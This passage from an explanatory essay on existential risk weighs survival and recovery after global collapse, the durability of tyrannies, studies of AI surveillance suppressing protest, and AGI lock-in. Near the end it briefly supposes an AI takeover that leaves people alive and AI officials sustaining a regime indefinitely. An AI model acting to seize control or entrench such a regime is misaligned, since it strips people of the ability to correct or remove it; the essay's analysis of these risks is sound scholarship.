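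An engineered pandemic could be worse than any of these. Ord put the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in 30, and RAND's team could not rule out extinction by disease. But a pandemic would leave farms, tools and libraries intact, so survivors would have more to rebuild with than after a nuclear war.

Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else on whether humanity would survive a collapse, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Rodriguez considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation:

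| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Above that level, people could live on leftover supplies while they learned to feed themselves. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, so many survivors would already know how.

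Survivors would also be scattered, and every group would have to fail for humanity to die out. If each of *n* groups has the same chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

Chance of extinction = pⁿ

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would be almost certain to die out.

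This result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a pathogen that keeps spreading, kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that extinction would be more likely than calculated if the groups' fates were linked.

Some experts are more pessimistic about whether civilisation would collapse in the first place. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, and several researchers at Princeton think it probably would, even if half of humanity or less died, because the modern economy is efficient but fragile. Rodriguez expects that four billion survivors could keep power, water and food systems running at least in some places. As evidence against easy optimism, she also notes that more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition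 died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years, because they didn't know how to hunt there.

Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the section about the first years without modern food, water and power, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Her conclusions are reasonable judgements rather than measurements.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

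Rodriguez did not estimate the chance that survivors would never regain advanced civilisation.

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people would probably rebuild, since isolated peoples have created civilisations at least seven times. Survivors would also have advantages that the first builders lacked, including domesticated plants and animals, metal in the ruins, and evidence that advanced technology is possible.

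This argument is stronger for farming and cities than for industry, which began only once, in Britain, where there was plenty of coal near the surface. People have since burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. The philosopher William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this could make it harder to industrialise again. Ord replies that abandoned mines and stockpiles would make the remaining coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. No industrial civilisation has ever had to start again, so there is no historical case that could settle the disagreement.

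Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, examines the history of societal collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). The book includes 324 case studies, from Bronze Age empires to Somalia, according to the Irish Times (2025). "Goliath" is Kemp's name for a society in which a few people dominate the rest through violence and control of resources. He argues that inequality usually increased before such societies fell, and that their fall often benefited ordinary people.

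In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer reports some of Kemp's evidence. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and they grew taller again after it fell. In the decade after Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, maternal mortality fell by 30% and extreme poverty by 20%. But a famine early in that decade killed more than 200,000 people in Somalia, so conditions can improve over ten years even when many people die at the start.

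States nearly always came back, often stronger. This supports Ord's expectation, but Kemp does not find it reassuring. The abstract of NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023) says collapses have usually been good for most people, "yet that is set to change in the future". Kemp compares modern society to a ladder without rungs, from which people fall further the higher they have climbed. Nuclear weapons make collapse more dangerous, and few people now could feed themselves if trade stopped. *The people's history of collapse*, a detailed review of the book, gives a Roman precedent. Regions that had belonged to the empire for centuries suffered badly when it fell, because they depended on a large market of specialised producers.

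Critics question how much Kemp can know about ordinary people. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) points out that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, which Kemp acknowledges. A reviewer excerpted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* says Kemp concedes that the first section contains "a lot of educated guesswork".

All of these collapses were local, which is a bigger problem for forecasting recovery. When Rome fell, Persia and China did not, and survivors could trade with other societies, learn from them or move to them. After a global collapse there might be no functioning society to help. The record is good evidence that people rebuild states, but much weaker evidence that they would rebuild a worldwide industrial economy.

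### What would make a tyranny permanent

Recovering from lock-in, a state of society that people can no longer undo, differs from rebuilding after a war because the subjects of a tyranny have to overcome someone who is trying to stop them.

*The Totalitarian Threat*, economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book, examines what ends such regimes. Leaders die, and their successors may believe in the system less. Stalin's successors relaxed his terror, and Mao's opened China's economy. Citizens and officials can also see that people in freer countries live better. A permanent regime would have to solve the succession problem, leave no attractive rival outside its borders, keep its soldiers loyal, and survive famines and other shocks.

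Wismayer reports that in Kemp's data on about 300 states, a state's risk of collapse rises for its first 200 years and then stays high. A world government would not have the foreign enemies that destroyed many of these states, but no known state has become immune to collapse.

A permanent dictatorship would have to be far less likely to fall than an ordinary one. If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, it lasts 50 years on average. Surveillance that halved the chance to 1% would double that to 100 years, which would be dreadful for the people living under it but not permanent. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of falling each year would have to be only about one in 14,000.

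### What AI surveillance does to protest

Existing AI seems to help governments suppress dissent. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, compares local unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and these purchases reduced later protests. The researchers used weather to separate the effect of the technology from other differences between places, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather increased unrest less where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

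Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that dictatorships that used more digital repression faced less risk of protest. In a related article, they reported that such regimes were also more likely to survive. But their measure of digital repression includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as AI, and strong governments may simply be better at both surveillance and staying in power.

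Neither study shows that a regime can become permanent. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. Police reportedly used phone data and cameras to find some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks of the protests.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Steven Feldstein's finding that AI surveillance has spread to every major region, in democracies as well as dictatorships. They worry that laws are not keeping up, even in countries with strong courts. This spread makes it easier for many governments to become repressive but does not unite them under one ruler. Repression could still become permanent worldwide if every country separately became a stable tyranny, though a reform or revolution in one country would then give the others an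 example to follow.

Writers on lock-in usually assume AI much more advanced than today's, because it could remove the weaknesses that Caplan identified. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could preserve a regime's goals exactly by keeping many copies of them and correcting any errors. AI officials and soldiers would not age, retire or sympathise with protesters. According to the paper, such institutions could last for millions of years.

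Today's systems can recognise a face in a crowd, but people still have to make the arrest, guard the prison and decide who rules next. Existing AI could matter more by helping a dictatorship survive until better AI makes its power permanent. In that case, today's surveillance would be an existential risk factor, but its importance would depend on systems that do not exist yet.

### Which claims depend on recovery

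Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends most directly on the evidence about rebuilding, because it ends in a collapse without recovery. If survivors would probably rebuild, most collapses of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would be global catastrophes but not existential ones. The same would be true of the new dark age Ahmed warns about, and of the pandemics or power grid shutdowns that people might cause with today's AI.

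If survivors would probably recover from a global collapse, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's claim is weaker but not refuted. Suppose existing AI adds one percentage point to the chance of a collapse, and survivors would recover nine times out of ten. AI would then add a tenth of a percentage point to existential risk by this route. Their argument about surveillance depends instead on whether a tyranny could last.

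Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not involve a collapse, so evidence about rebuilding matters little to it. The argument depends instead on whether people could ever regain control. The outcome of an AI takeover that left people alive would depend on the same question.

Whittaker and Buolamwini's claim is about ruined lives, and Eisikovits and Vallor's is about judgement. Both concern harm to particular people, whatever happens to humanity later, so neither depends on the damage being permanent.
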